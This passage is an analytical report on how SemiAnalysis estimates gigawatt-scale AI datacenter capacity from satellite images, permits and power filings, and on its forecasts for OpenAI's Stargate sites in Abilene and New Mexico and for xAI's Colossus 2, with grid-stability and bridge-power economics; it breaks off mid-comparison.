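# SemiAnalysis on gigawatt AI datacenters and the Stargate build-out, 2025

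## How SemiAnalysis measures a datacenter before it opens

SemiAnalysis, a research firm founded by the analyst Dylan Patel, studies the semiconductor industry and the datacenters that house AI chips. It publishes a partly free newsletter and sells forecasts to companies and investors. In 2025 the newsletter covered the first AI campuses (groups of datacenter buildings on one site or on closely linked sites) planned to use a gigawatt or more of electricity, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. These campuses were for four leading AI developers, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Anthropic. SemiAnalysis's analysts worked largely from satellite images and permit files, and they often published a site's size and likely opening date before the companies gave details.

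The figures come from the firm's Datacenter Industry Model, an Excel workbook updated quarterly. According to the product page, SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model*, it covers more than 5,000 facilities and 200 companies, with data from 2017 and forecasts to 2032. Hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, buy it to track one another's construction. Makers of chips, power equipment and cooling buy it to plan their supply, and investors buy it to judge all of these companies. A newsletter subscription does not include it, so outsiders see only what the firm releases in articles. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, September 2025) includes some of the data and refers readers to a May 2025 article on the Middle East and to Datacenter Anatomy, a series on datacenter equipment.

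### Counting in watts

Companies seldom disclose how many chips a site will hold, and the chips change from year to year, so electricity is a steadier unit of measurement. A building can run only as many chips as its power supply and cooling allow, and an outsider can estimate both from the equipment around it. Capital cost also rises with power capacity. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the research institute's open database of AI datacenters, puts this cost at about $38 billion per gigawatt of computers, including $26 billion for servers and networking. The amount of computing per watt depends on the chip.

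A figure in megawatts (MW) can refer to either IT power or facility power, and the two differ enough that mixing them makes comparisons misleading. IT power, which SemiAnalysis calls critical IT power, is the electricity available to the computers. Facility power adds cooling, conversion losses and lighting. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is facility power capacity divided by IT power capacity. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the owner of a building with 100 MW of IT power has to secure 140 MW, and a campus with 1 GW of facility power has only about 714 MW for its computers. At a peak PUE of 1.2, the same campus would have about 833 MW for them.

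Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better evidence. Companies usually publish their average PUE, which tends to be lower than the peak because cooling uses the most power on hot summer days. Google's average in 2025 was 1.09.

### The evidence at each stage of building

The first records of a site appear when a developer assembles land, asks for rezoning and applies for permits. Air-quality permits are the most useful of these records because nearly every datacenter has diesel backup generators, and the applications list their number and size. The generators' combined capacity often matches the facility's peak power, though Epoch AI warns that the largest AI sites increasingly install far less backup. Permits also show only what companies plan to build, and companies may shrink, enlarge or postpone those plans.

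Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite, at ten metres per pixel, are detailed enough to date the clearing of land and the closing of a roof, and to check developers' announcements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* followed a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, whose developer announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. Images from that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel neared completion only around August, though the developer may have defined completion differently.

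TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on the AI power crisis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis projects when capacity will open from the date work begins and the operator's usual pace of building. The digest is a weak source because it is a second-hand summary of an interview. In its published rule, Epoch AI allows 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, and longer if cooling or power equipment has not appeared by then.

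Once the shell is up and the cooling equipment is being installed, an analyst can estimate the size of the site. This requires images with a resolution of about 30 centimetres per pixel, which is sharp enough to count fans. An air-cooled chiller is a box with many small fans on top, while a cooling tower, which removes heat by evaporating water, has a few large ones. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, out of sight.

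A datacenter gets its power through a substation, which in the United States is usually an open grey lot full of transformers. The substation's footprint gives a rough estimate of its capacity. At xAI's first Memphis datacenter, the Federation of American Scientists compared one substation with a neighbouring one of known size and inferred about 150 MW, which agreed with the local utility's announcement. A finished substation may not have its power supply yet, so SemiAnalysis checks this through utility filings and public-records requests.

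The last stage, when the computers are running, is almost impossible to see from above. A roof hides the chips, and a working datacenter looks much like one that is finished but not yet running. SemiAnalysis therefore checks each site against its estimates of chip shipments. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal images.

### 119 chillers in Memphis

The September 2025 article on Colossus 2, xAI's second datacenter in Memphis, Tennessee, is a good place to see the arithmetic. xAI had bought a warehouse there in March. By 22 August Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues counted 119 air-cooled chillers, which they took to be roughly 200 MW of cooling, enough for about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. They give these three numbers without the steps between them, but division recovers the assumptions:

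- 200 MW ÷ 119 chillers ≈ 1.7 MW per chiller
- 200 MW ÷ 110,000 chips ≈ 1.8 kW per chip

The 1.8 kW covers the chip and a share of the CPUs, memory and networking in the same rack. With 72 chips to a rack, the total is about 131 kW per rack. Strictly, a "GB200" is a module with two graphics processors, but Epoch AI has found that people in the industry who quote such totals usually mean single graphics processors. The 1.8 kW figure supports that reading here, because splitting it between two graphics processors would leave each with 0.9 kW, less than the processor alone can draw.

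None of this proves that 110,000 chips were running, or even on site. Musk had posted a picture of some installed racks in July, but Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that xAI still had to raise the capital for the chips. Their image showed no substation or turbines because the electricity was to come from a plant across the state line in Mississippi. They also warned on their chart of a lag between a datacenter being ready and its chips being ready.

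A chiller count works better as an upper limit on a datacenter's capacity. *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (Tom's Hardware, January 2026) used one this way, citing Epoch AI's estimate of 350 MW of cooling to dispute Musk's claim of a gigawatt.

### Epoch AI's published method

How SemiAnalysis gets from a chiller to a megawatt is a trade secret. Epoch AI does a similar job in public, which makes it the best available guide to how large the errors might be. Epoch AI uses two formulas:

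- IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

A statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products estimates each unit's capacity from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and its floor space. Chillers also remove heat from power supplies and lighting, so dividing the cooling capacity by the overhead leaves the computers' share. For a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, with seven cooling towers that each have two 5.5-metre fans, the model estimated 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit listed the water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

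Few checks come out that well. Product specifications suggest that true capacity could be double or half the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch AI had another reference value, its predictions were between 77% and 118% of that value, but it had tuned the model on the same data, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. More generally, Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If SemiAnalysis's 200 MW figure for Colossus 2 had the same error, the range would be 143 to 280 MW, or about 79,000 to 154,000 chips, with a one-in-five chance that the true value was outside that range.

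Misidentifying cooling equipment causes larger errors than miscounting it. Epoch AI once applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater datacenter in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size, because the units were actually air-cooled condensers. That error was large enough to notice, but a 50% error might not have been. The method doesn't work for standard Amazon buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors, with no obvious fans outside, so Epoch AI leaves them out of its cooling model.

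Estimates are more reliable when they draw on several kinds of evidence. In June 2026, after Colossus 2 had grown, Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* estimated its IT power at about 850 MW from its cooling and about 900 MW from its turbines. The figure inferred from a company filing was at least about 830 MW.

### Project Jupiter and the permit file

Chillers don't help measure the capacity of a site that has buildings but no electricity, such as Project Jupiter in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. STACK Infrastructure is developing it for Oracle as part of Stargate, OpenAI's wider building programme. The plan depended entirely on on-site power, generated at or beside the datacenter rather than drawn from the public grid. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) reconstruct what happened from state and federal filings in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*.

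The applicant sought permits for two separate gas-fired power plants, East and West. Under federal air-quality rules, a plant of this kind that can emit 250 tons or more of a pollutant a year counts as a major source and faces a longer, stricter review. The applicant requested nitrogen oxide caps of 248.90 tons for East and 249.97 tons for West. Each was just below the threshold, but as one plant they would have totaled almost 499 tons, nearly twice the threshold. In December 2025 the New Mexico Environment Department replied that East could emit up to 521 tons and West up to 388. The West application also left the choice of its 34 turbines open, "depending on availability for purchase", at a time when buyers were waiting years for turbines.

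In March 2026 the department moved its decision from April to July and ordered a public hearing, citing some 7,155 comments. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that SemiAnalysis warned its clients of a delay that month. On 27 April Oracle withdrew the turbine applications and switched to fuel cells from Bloom Energy. Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without a flame, so they form very little nitrogen oxide. The new plan's target was about 37 tons a year.

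Using fuel cells eased the permit problem but not the fuel problem, since they also need gas. The site was to receive 400,000 dekatherms a day through a single new pipeline. That is about 4.9 GW of heat, or 2.4 GW of electricity if the fuel cells convert half of it, which is consistent with the 2.45 GW that ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026) gives for the campus.

The pipeline company, Transwestern, had a contract to deliver gas by 15 August 2026. On 20 March the State Land Office refused it a route across state land. In April the staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves interstate pipelines, protested that the state's historic preservation office had not given its approval. Transwestern missed the 30-day deadline to resolve this, and on 15 May the commission opened a full review with an analysis of alternative routes. Knuhtsen and colleagues then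 moved their forecast for first power from 2027 to 2029. Oracle told investors on 10 June that it would deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027.

Later news has mostly been bad for Oracle, but it does not confirm SemiAnalysis's forecast of first power in 2029. *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that the pipeline had slipped to February 2027. If that date held, gas would still arrive long before 2029. In September, the state's Supreme Court lifted a stay on the air permit (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*). By October, Oracle was considering bringing gas in by truck (Gentin, 2026, *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter*).

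The permit was still undecided. Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026) reported that state staff had seen some modelled pollutant concentrations double for the fuel cell plant. A day later, Oracle's *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%* announced a revised design. Gentin (2026) found in *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* that work on the power plant had not begun by the middle of that month. Most recently, on 5 November, the state and the developers jointly asked to postpone the permit hearing. Gentin (2026) noted in *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* that the finished buildings still had no power.

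Meeting Oracle's date now requires a permit, a power plant and a gas supply within about seven months. SemiAnalysis was right to doubt the date, and did so early. Nobody yet knows whether the actual date will be 2029 or some time in 2027 or 2028.

### How accurate is the firm?

SemiAnalysis describes its forecasts as the most reliable in the field. Outsiders can check very little of this, because most of the figures are behind a paywall and the public articles also serve as advertising. Knuhtsen and colleagues ask whether the cloud company Nebius will meet its 2026 targets, but they refer readers to the paid model for the answer and reserve their account of the next big delay for subscribers.

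Over six months, SemiAnalysis's forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 moved by about 1% for datacenters that hyperscalers build for themselves, and by less than 5% for those they and others rent. These are the main figures the firm offers in public, and they show that the forecast is stable. Its accuracy can be tested only against the megawatts operators have delivered when the year ends. The firm also predicted that the cloud company CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues call this prediction a success because it equals CoreWeave's own guidance, but that guidance is also a forecast, so the prediction still has to be checked against the power CoreWeave delivers.

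SemiAnalysis's dated observations of single sites are stronger evidence. In Denton, Texas, the developer Core Scientific was due to complete a large part of the 250 MW it had promised CoreWeave by the end of 2025. An image from 29 October showed several buildings without chillers, and Knuhtsen and colleagues say SemiAnalysis warned clients before CoreWeave's next earnings report. In New Jersey, the builder of a Nebius datacenter had promised 100 MW by the end of 2025, but in mid-December the chillers for the second 25 MW were still being installed. Anyone with the same images could repeat these checks, but SemiAnalysis chose the cases itself and has not published a list of its misses alongside them.

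### The dispute with Sightline Climate

Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote their June 2026 article to dispute a rival estimate from Sightline Climate, a data company that also has a product to sell and names EDF, NextEra and Southern Company among its clients (Sightline Climate, 2026). In February, *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026) reported that Sightline was tracking 777 projects worldwide, each above 50 MW and announced since 2024. Their developers had scheduled at least 16 GW for 2026, of which about 5 GW was under construction and 11 GW had made no visible progress. Because building typically takes 12 to 18 months and 26% of the capacity due in 2025 had been delayed, Wang expected 30% to 50% of the 2026 total to be late.

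The claim became stronger as outlets repeated it. Wang had said in Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* that delay was the norm and that Sightline had counted only nine cancellations. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) likewise reported only possible delays, affecting up to half of the projects due worldwide that year. TechSpot later applied the figure to American datacenters that would be "delayed or canceled". Sightline had contributed to this by warning in its own headline that half the pipeline "may not materialize".

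SemiAnalysis ignores the developer's opening date and looks at what the project already has. Knuhtsen and colleagues treat a project as past the riskiest phase once it has at least two, and preferably all three, of secured land, a defined source of power and approved permits. They place early-stage projects without these in 2028 or later, so a delay to one of them doesn't change the 2026 forecast. One of their examples is Data City in Texas, which was announced at 5 GW, with 300 MW to open in 2026, but satellite images show no work at the site. By April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing over 410 GW of requests from large users, on a grid whose record demand is about 85 GW, which gives an idea of the scale of such proposals.

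Sightline measured the gap between announced capacity and construction, while SemiAnalysis forecasts what operators will deliver, which explains much of their disagreement. Half of the announced capacity can be late with little change to the delivery forecast.

The remaining disagreement is about how much capacity is under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues respond to a US version of Sightline's count, which has 5 GW under construction out of 12 GW due in 2026. They say that the two largest hyperscalers alone are building more than 5 GW. They are probably right that Sightline misses a good deal, since its list leaves out anything announced before 2024 and depends on companies that often don't disclose their schedules. But the two figures are not directly comparable. Sightline's 5 GW covers only capacity due in 2026 that was under construction in February. SemiAnalysis's figure dates from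 June, after four more months of building, and Knuhtsen and colleagues do not say how much of it is due in 2026.

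## OpenAI, Oracle and Crusoe in Abilene, Texas

On 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration, President Donald Trump announced Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. The partners planned to spend up to $500 billion on 10 GW of datacenters, according to Reuters' *Oracle and OpenAI drop Texas data center expansion plan, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Elon Musk objected that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the first site was already under construction and invited Musk to visit.

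Two days after the announcement, Patel, Knuhtsen and colleagues (2025) wrote in *OpenAI Stargate Joint Venture Demystified* that both men were partly right. SoftBank did not have nearly enough money, but construction was under way in Abilene, and SemiAnalysis had publicly described the site four months earlier. The analysts considered only the first phase certain, and it accounted for just part of the $100 billion that the partners said was committed.

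In June, Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025) of SemiAnalysis went further, writing in *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* that the joint venture "doesn't really exist". Oracle had already booked a deal for about 880 MW in Abilene with OpenAI itself, and the analysts expected any later contract with the joint venture to replace OpenAI's demand rather than add to it. They therefore disagreed with investors who were tempted to think that the first $100 billion was still to come because Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison had said that no Stargate contracts had been signed.

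Part of the confusion came from the name Stargate, which people use for the joint venture, OpenAI's wider building programme, and the Abilene campus, the programme's first site.

### Who pays whom

Crusoe, a former cryptocurrency miner, develops the Abilene buildings. Oracle leases them and fills them with Nvidia chips that it owns, and OpenAI rents the computing from Oracle. Ontiveros and colleagues estimated the terms:

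- Oracle leased about 220 MW of IT power in mid-2024 and about 660 MW more in early 2025.
- The leases run for 15 years and are worth $15–20 billion in total, or $1.0–1.3 billion a year.
- OpenAI's contracts run for five years and cost it close to $10 billion a year.

Crusoe needed a tenant like Oracle because a datacenter developer usually takes seven to nine years to earn back its investment. Smaller cloud companies rent out their chips on contracts of two or three years, or five at most, and many have poor credit ratings, so developers who rely on them struggle to borrow. Oracle had an investment-grade rating and was willing to sign a 15-year lease. According to the research firm Sacra, the project's financing includes $9.6 billion of debt from JPMorgan and $5 billion of equity from Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl.

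Oracle took on two risks in return. OpenAI might be unable to pay, since it was losing money and had annualised revenue of about $2 billion in mid-2024, a fifth of what it would owe each year. And even if OpenAI paid in full, Oracle's lease would run ten years longer than the OpenAI contracts, and Oracle would owe $10–13 billion in rent for those years.

The credit risk looks like the larger of the two. Five years of payments from OpenAI would bring Oracle about $50 billion. At Epoch AI's figure of $26 billion per gigawatt, servers and networking for 880 MW cost about $23 billion, and the full 15-year lease adds $15–20 billion. That leaves $7–12 billion for electricity, staff and interest. On these rough numbers, Oracle could come close to covering the full lease within five years, but only if OpenAI pays.

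Oracle has since offered some evidence of what older chips are worth. In September 2026, its co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk said that chips whose contracts expired that quarter had found customers at 20% higher prices, though most were at least four years old, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. But those renewals came during a shortage, and OpenAI's contracts for all eight Abilene buildings will end within about a year of one another. Oracle is also less able to absorb a mistake than its rivals. It had $125 billion of debt, a lower credit rating than the largest cloud companies and a quarterly cash outflow of $5.4 billion, according to 凤凰网's *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (2026).

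### Grid power and a gas plant

According to Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel's *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (2025), developers in Texas requested tens of gigawatts of new grid connections every month in 2025, but the grid operator approved barely more than 1 GW over 12 months. Abilene had a head start because its developers had first planned a cryptocurrency mine there. The site had a 200 MW substation dating from 2022. A second substation, with 1 GW of capacity, was unfinished when the first building opened in September 2025 and looked nearly complete in January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

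Crusoe also built a 360 MW gas plant on the site. It has five aeroderivative turbines (jet engines adapted to drive a generator) from GE Vernova and five Titan 350 industrial turbines from Caterpillar's Solar subsidiary. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reported in June 2026 that Texas approved a permit for the plant in six days. According to satellite analysis in Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*, construction took 13 months, from December 2024 to January 2026.

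Oracle has described the plant as backup, but Altman said on a visit in 2025, "We're burning gas to run this data center." O'Brien (2026) reports both remarks in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*. Altman's description fits the power figures better, at least for the early months. Epoch AI considers the older substation sufficient for the first two buildings, yet their computers alone can draw 206 MW. The whole campus has about 1.2 GW of facility power for 824 MW of IT power, and at that ratio two buildings need about 300 MW at peak. Gas could have supplied the 100 MW that the substation couldn't.

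### The case for bridge power

SemiAnalysis calls this arrangement bridge power: on-site generators run a datacenter until its grid connection is ready, and may then serve as backup. The argument for it rests on how much a running AI datacenter earns. Pandey and colleagues put the revenue at $10–12 million per megawatt a year, so opening 200 MW six months early brings in:

200 MW × 0.5 years × $10–12 million = $1.0–1.2 billion

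The generators cost much less than that. For a site that needs 200 MW, Pandey and colleagues suggest nine 30 MW aeroderivative turbines, with seven running, one ready to start and one free for maintenance. At their prices, these would cost about $460–540 million. A training cluster can run with fewer spares, since large training runs already stop and restart when chips fail. Once the grid connection arrives, fast-starting turbines can also replace the usual diesel backup.

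The $1.0–1.2 billion is revenue, though, and the owner still has to pay for the chips that generate it. If a customer's five-year contract starts on the day of delivery, opening early also doesn't add a sixth year of income. The gain is then smaller, because the owner only gets the money sooner and uses the chips while they are still new. For an AI developer racing its competitors, the earlier start may be worth more than either benefit.

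The choice of generator depends on price, speed and what the factories can deliver. Pandey and colleagues gave these figures for December 2025:

| Generator | Size of one unit | Capital cost per kW | Cold start to full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–60 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 5–10 minutes |
| Industrial gas turbine | 5–50 MW | $1,500–1,800 | about 20 minutes |
| Reciprocating engine | 3–20 MW | $1,700–2,000 | about 10 minutes |
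| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | $3,000–4,000 | not published |

Buyers waited one to three years for turbines and 15 to 24 months for engines. Fuel cells, Oracle's choice for Project Jupiter, cost about twice as much, but crews can install them in weeks. Large combined-cycle plants, which reuse exhaust heat to make more electricity, burn the least fuel per unit of power, but they take about two years to build after a wait of several years for the turbine. Pandey and colleagues observed that, in practice, buyers usually choose the supplier that can still take orders.

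A site that never connects to the grid needs more equipment because it has no grid power to keep it running when a generator fails. The programme's campus in Shackelford County, next to Abilene, is the main example. The developer, Vantage, plans 1.4 GW of IT power there and 2.3 GW of gas engines, a surplus of 64%. Cooling and other losses use most of that surplus, raising the site's peak demand to between 1.96 and 2.1 GW, which a grid connection would also have to supply. That leaves a reserve of 10–17%, or roughly 200 to 340 MW, which costs between $340 million and $680 million.

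Cleanview's later figure for Shackelford is larger, at 2.58 GW from more than 670 engines. If each engine runs continuously and needs minor servicing every 2,000 hours, as Pandey and colleagues assume, staff will service about 56 engines a week.

Cleanview doubts that the strategy has worked. Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, told Stanford students that its datacenters cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt with the gas plants included, compared with a typical $9–11 billion for a building without chips. At SemiAnalysis's prices, the generators would add only about $3 billion per gigawatt, even with Shackelford's surplus. The rest of the difference is perhaps the cost of building so fast. Cleanview also cites a report in The Information that power and cooling faults took the Abilene campus offline for days at a time in its first winter.

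The time saved at Abilene was probably modest as well. Crusoe finished the gas plant the same month the second substation looked nearly complete, so the plant may have bridged a gap of only a few months. Amazon's campus for Anthropic in Indiana, which runs on grid power, had passed a gigawatt by March 2026, when Abilene had two buildings running.

### Swings in training load

Connecting to the grid brings a different problem, because the chips in a training run work in step. Their power use rises and falls together, from full power to nearly idle when they save their progress or wait for data from one another. In *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale*, Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey (2025) cite Meta's experience with Llama 3. Its 24,000 chips used about 30 MW of IT power, and demand could jump by tens of megawatts in an instant. Coal and gas plants can adjust their output by only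 5 to 50 MW a minute. Meta's engineers kept consumption level with a software setting that gave idle chips pointless calculations. At a gigawatt, that would waste tens of millions of dollars of electricity a year.

The article's warning of a blackout for millions is based mainly on another danger: many datacenters might disconnect from the grid at once. When a tree or an animal short-circuits a power line, the voltage dips across a wide area. A datacenter's backup system can cover one dip with batteries, but after several in a row it may disconnect from the grid and start the generators. If many datacenters do this together, the grid suddenly has more supply than demand, its frequency rises, and other equipment may shut down to protect itself.

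Two engineers presented studies of this at a May 2025 meeting of ERCOT, the Texas grid operator. Yunzhi Cheng simulated a fault on a high-voltage line in West Texas under four sets of conditions. At least 1.5 GW of datacenters disconnected in every case, and in the worst case all 2.5 GW then in West Texas did. Luis Hinojosa calculated that the grid could withstand a loss of up to 2.6 GW across the state but only 2.0 GW in West Texas, which is less than the loss in Cheng's worst case.

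A similar event happened in Virginia in July 2024, when a faulty line led 1.5 GW of datacenters to disconnect, though the utility avoided a major outage. Ontiveros and colleagues also compare the Texas scenario to the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, but that blackout began with a loss of 2.2 GW of generation rather than demand. Neither the Virginia event nor Cheng's simulation depended on AI training. But AI campuses are larger, and at full load Abilene's 1.2 GW would be more than half of the West Texas limit. Shackelford could not cause this problem because it makes its own power.

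Tesla proposed large batteries as the remedy. A battery can absorb or release hundreds of megawatts within seconds, which smooths the swings in power demand from training. If a datacenter disconnects, its battery can also charge from the grid for a while, so demand doesn't drop all at once. Ontiveros and colleagues estimated that a gigawatt site would need close to $1 billion of batteries on top of its usual backup equipment.

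Cheng tested a much cheaper device, the synchronous condenser, a heavy spinning machine that steadies the voltage. With one at every West Texas datacenter, the simulated loss fell to between 1.3 and 1.9 GW, just under the regional limit. The condensers cost $10–20 million per gigawatt. They do little for swings that last longer than a few seconds, and the loss will not stay under the limit if datacenter demand in West Texas passes 10 GW, which SemiAnalysis expected to happen soon.

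### Eight buildings in Abilene

SemiAnalysis was right that the Abilene deal was real. Epoch AI dates the opening of each building as follows:

| Buildings | Operating by | Total IT power | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 September 2025 | 103 MW | Crusoe's announcement and a satellite image |
| 2 | 24 December 2025 | 206 MW | completion date in a state filing |
| 3 and 4 | 23 May 2026 | 412 MW | satellite images and a post by Oracle |
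| 5 and 6 | 10 September 2026 | 618 MW | Oracle's statement to investors |
| 7 and 8 | 1 November 2026 | 824 MW | extrapolation from a March image |

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), published on 17 April, listed four buildings in Abilene as operating. Five days later Oracle posted that 200 MW was running there, the capacity of only two buildings. Epoch AI has since changed its date for buildings 3 and 4 to late May.

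Even a May date may be too early. Cleanview found from a Crusoe press release that the two buildings, which Crusoe had planned to finish in March, were still not online in June. Oracle's delivery figures also suggest a later date. Oracle delivered 131,000 chips in Abilene in the quarter that began on 1 June, 1.9 times as many as in the previous quarter, which implies about 69,000 from March to May. Crusoe has said that each building holds 50,000 chips. If the first two buildings were full by March, the next two had received only about two-thirds of their chips by the end of May.

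The 618 MW figure is the firmest in the table, because Magouyrk gave it to investors on 10 September and said it was 75% of the campus. He also said OpenAI had trained its GPT-6 Astra model there. The 824 MW figure is an estimate. In March, building 8 looked about as far along as building 3 had seven months before it opened, so Epoch AI estimated that building 8 would open seven months later. Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings, and Crusoe had promised them only by the end of 2026.

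SemiAnalysis's estimate of the campus's size has held up well. SemiAnalysis published a figure of 880 MW before any building was running, about 7% above the 824 MW total for eight buildings of 103 MW each.

### The expansion that went to Microsoft

In September 2025 the companies announced that they might add another 600 MW near the Abilene campus. On 6 March 2026, Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reported that they had dropped the expansion after long negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing needs, and that Meta was considering the site. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* recounts that Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect". Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, then confirmed the main point, writing that the company had considered expanding in Abilene but chose to put the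 capacity elsewhere.

The Information reported that OpenAI had declined the expansion several weeks before the news broke, and that Oracle had intended to go ahead for another customer before it too withdrew. On 27 March Crusoe (2026) announced a 900 MW campus for Microsoft next door, with two buildings of 336 MW of IT power each, a battery and its own 900 MW power plant. Crusoe expects to switch on the first building in mid-2027. Microsoft's arrival contradicted some investors' view that the episode was a sign of weakening demand for AI computing. It is weaker evidence on whether Oracle could have financed the expansion, the other half of Bloomberg's explanation.

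### The six other American sites

Abilene is still the only site in OpenAI's programme known to have delivered computing power. In April 2026 Epoch AI found work under way at all six of the others:

| Site | Planned facility power | Main power source | Progress by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | on-site gas | roofing the first building |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico (Project Jupiter) | 2.2 GW | on-site gas | foundations |
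| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | on-site, type unknown | steel frame and roofing |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | grid | foundations |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | grid | foundations |
| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 GW | grid | some land cleared |

Epoch AI projected that the first five would reach full capacity at the end of 2028. The Lordstown site is mainly a factory for servers and datacenter equipment, and the town has since banned further datacenters.

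Shackelford and Milam are the nearest to opening. Vantage had promised to hand over its first Shackelford building in late 2026, and filings for Milam listed October as the date for its first building. After a handover the tenant still has to install chips, so computing would start some months later. *Oracle Turns Up The AI Heat With Cloud Infrastructure Boom, Agentic Apps* (Kovar, 2026) reports that in September Magouyrk described Shackelford as Oracle's next gigawatt-scale campus but said that it and the Michigan, Wisconsin and New Mexico sites had supplied no capacity that quarter. Asked about delays in Wisconsin and New Mexico, he replied that large sites open in stages over many quarters, so one late site does not cause a sudden shortfall in Oracle's plans.

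OpenAI has meanwhile kept adding to the programme. In August it leased a 10 GW campus from SB Energy, the SoftBank subsidiary building the Milam site (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). That lease alone is as large as the whole programme Trump announced in January 2025.

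## xAI's Colossus 2 and Meta's Prometheus and Hyperion

SemiAnalysis expected two companies to reach a gigawatt before the Abilene campus did. In July 2025 it reported that Meta was on track to be the first AI lab with a gigawatt cluster. In September its headline instead called xAI's Colossus 2 the "First Gigawatt Datacenter In The World". Both companies put speed ahead of cost and reliability. xAI ran its site on rented gas turbines, and Meta housed many of its chips in tents.

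### A warehouse in Memphis and a power plant in Mississippi

On 7 March 2025 xAI bought a million-square-foot warehouse in Memphis and 100 acres of neighbouring land. Its plans for the area had already met opposition in Tennessee, so it bought a former Duke Energy power plant just across the state line, in Southaven, Mississippi. It then built power lines to carry electricity to Memphis, which Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues called a "genius move". xAI also installed Tesla Megapack batteries, which mattered more here than they would have in Abilene because Colossus 2 had no grid connection to absorb swings in demand during training.

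xAI rented turbines from Solaris Energy Infrastructure to avoid the long wait for new ones. The contracts came to 1,140 MW, two-thirds of Solaris's order book. About 240 MW of this was for xAI's first Memphis datacenter, and the other 900 MW was to belong to a joint venture in which xAI held 49.9%. In September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues counted about 460 MW of turbines installed or under construction. Solaris expected to have over 1.1 GW running for xAI by the second quarter of 2027.

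xAI had more than that in place about a year early, though not from Solaris alone. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* counts about 59 turbines in Southaven in mid-May 2026, with a capacity of 1.3 GW. SpaceX, which had bought xAI earlier in the year and renamed it SpaceXAI, agreed in April to spend about $2 billion on mobile turbines. By July state regulators counted 69, and Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, puts the plant's capacity at about 1,775 MW.

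In September 2025 it was less clear how xAI would pay for the chips. Colossus 2 needed tens of billions of dollars, and most of xAI's revenue came from X, the social network it had merged with. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues thought xAI would probably make a Saudi deal in which investors would fund the company and it would build a large datacenter in the kingdom. Failing that, they expected Musk to turn to Tesla or borrow against his shares. Instead, the money came through SpaceX, which took over xAI and raised $75 billion by going public. By August 2026 the site had cost about $35.8 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, and it was also earning money from outside customers, including Anthropic.

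### Six months against fifteen

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that xAI had built in six months what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15. The two periods probably don't end at the same milestone. xAI's six months run from the purchase of the Memphis warehouse to 22 August, when chillers for about 200 MW stood outside. The analysts give no dates for Abilene, but 15 months before its first building opened in September 2025 is June 2024, about when Oracle signed its first lease. If they used those dates, they compared the time to a working datacenter in Abilene with the time to a building in Memphis that was only ready to be cooled. On 8 September, Epoch AI still saw turbines in Southaven that xAI had not fully connected.

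Epoch AI's opening dates allow a fairer comparison:

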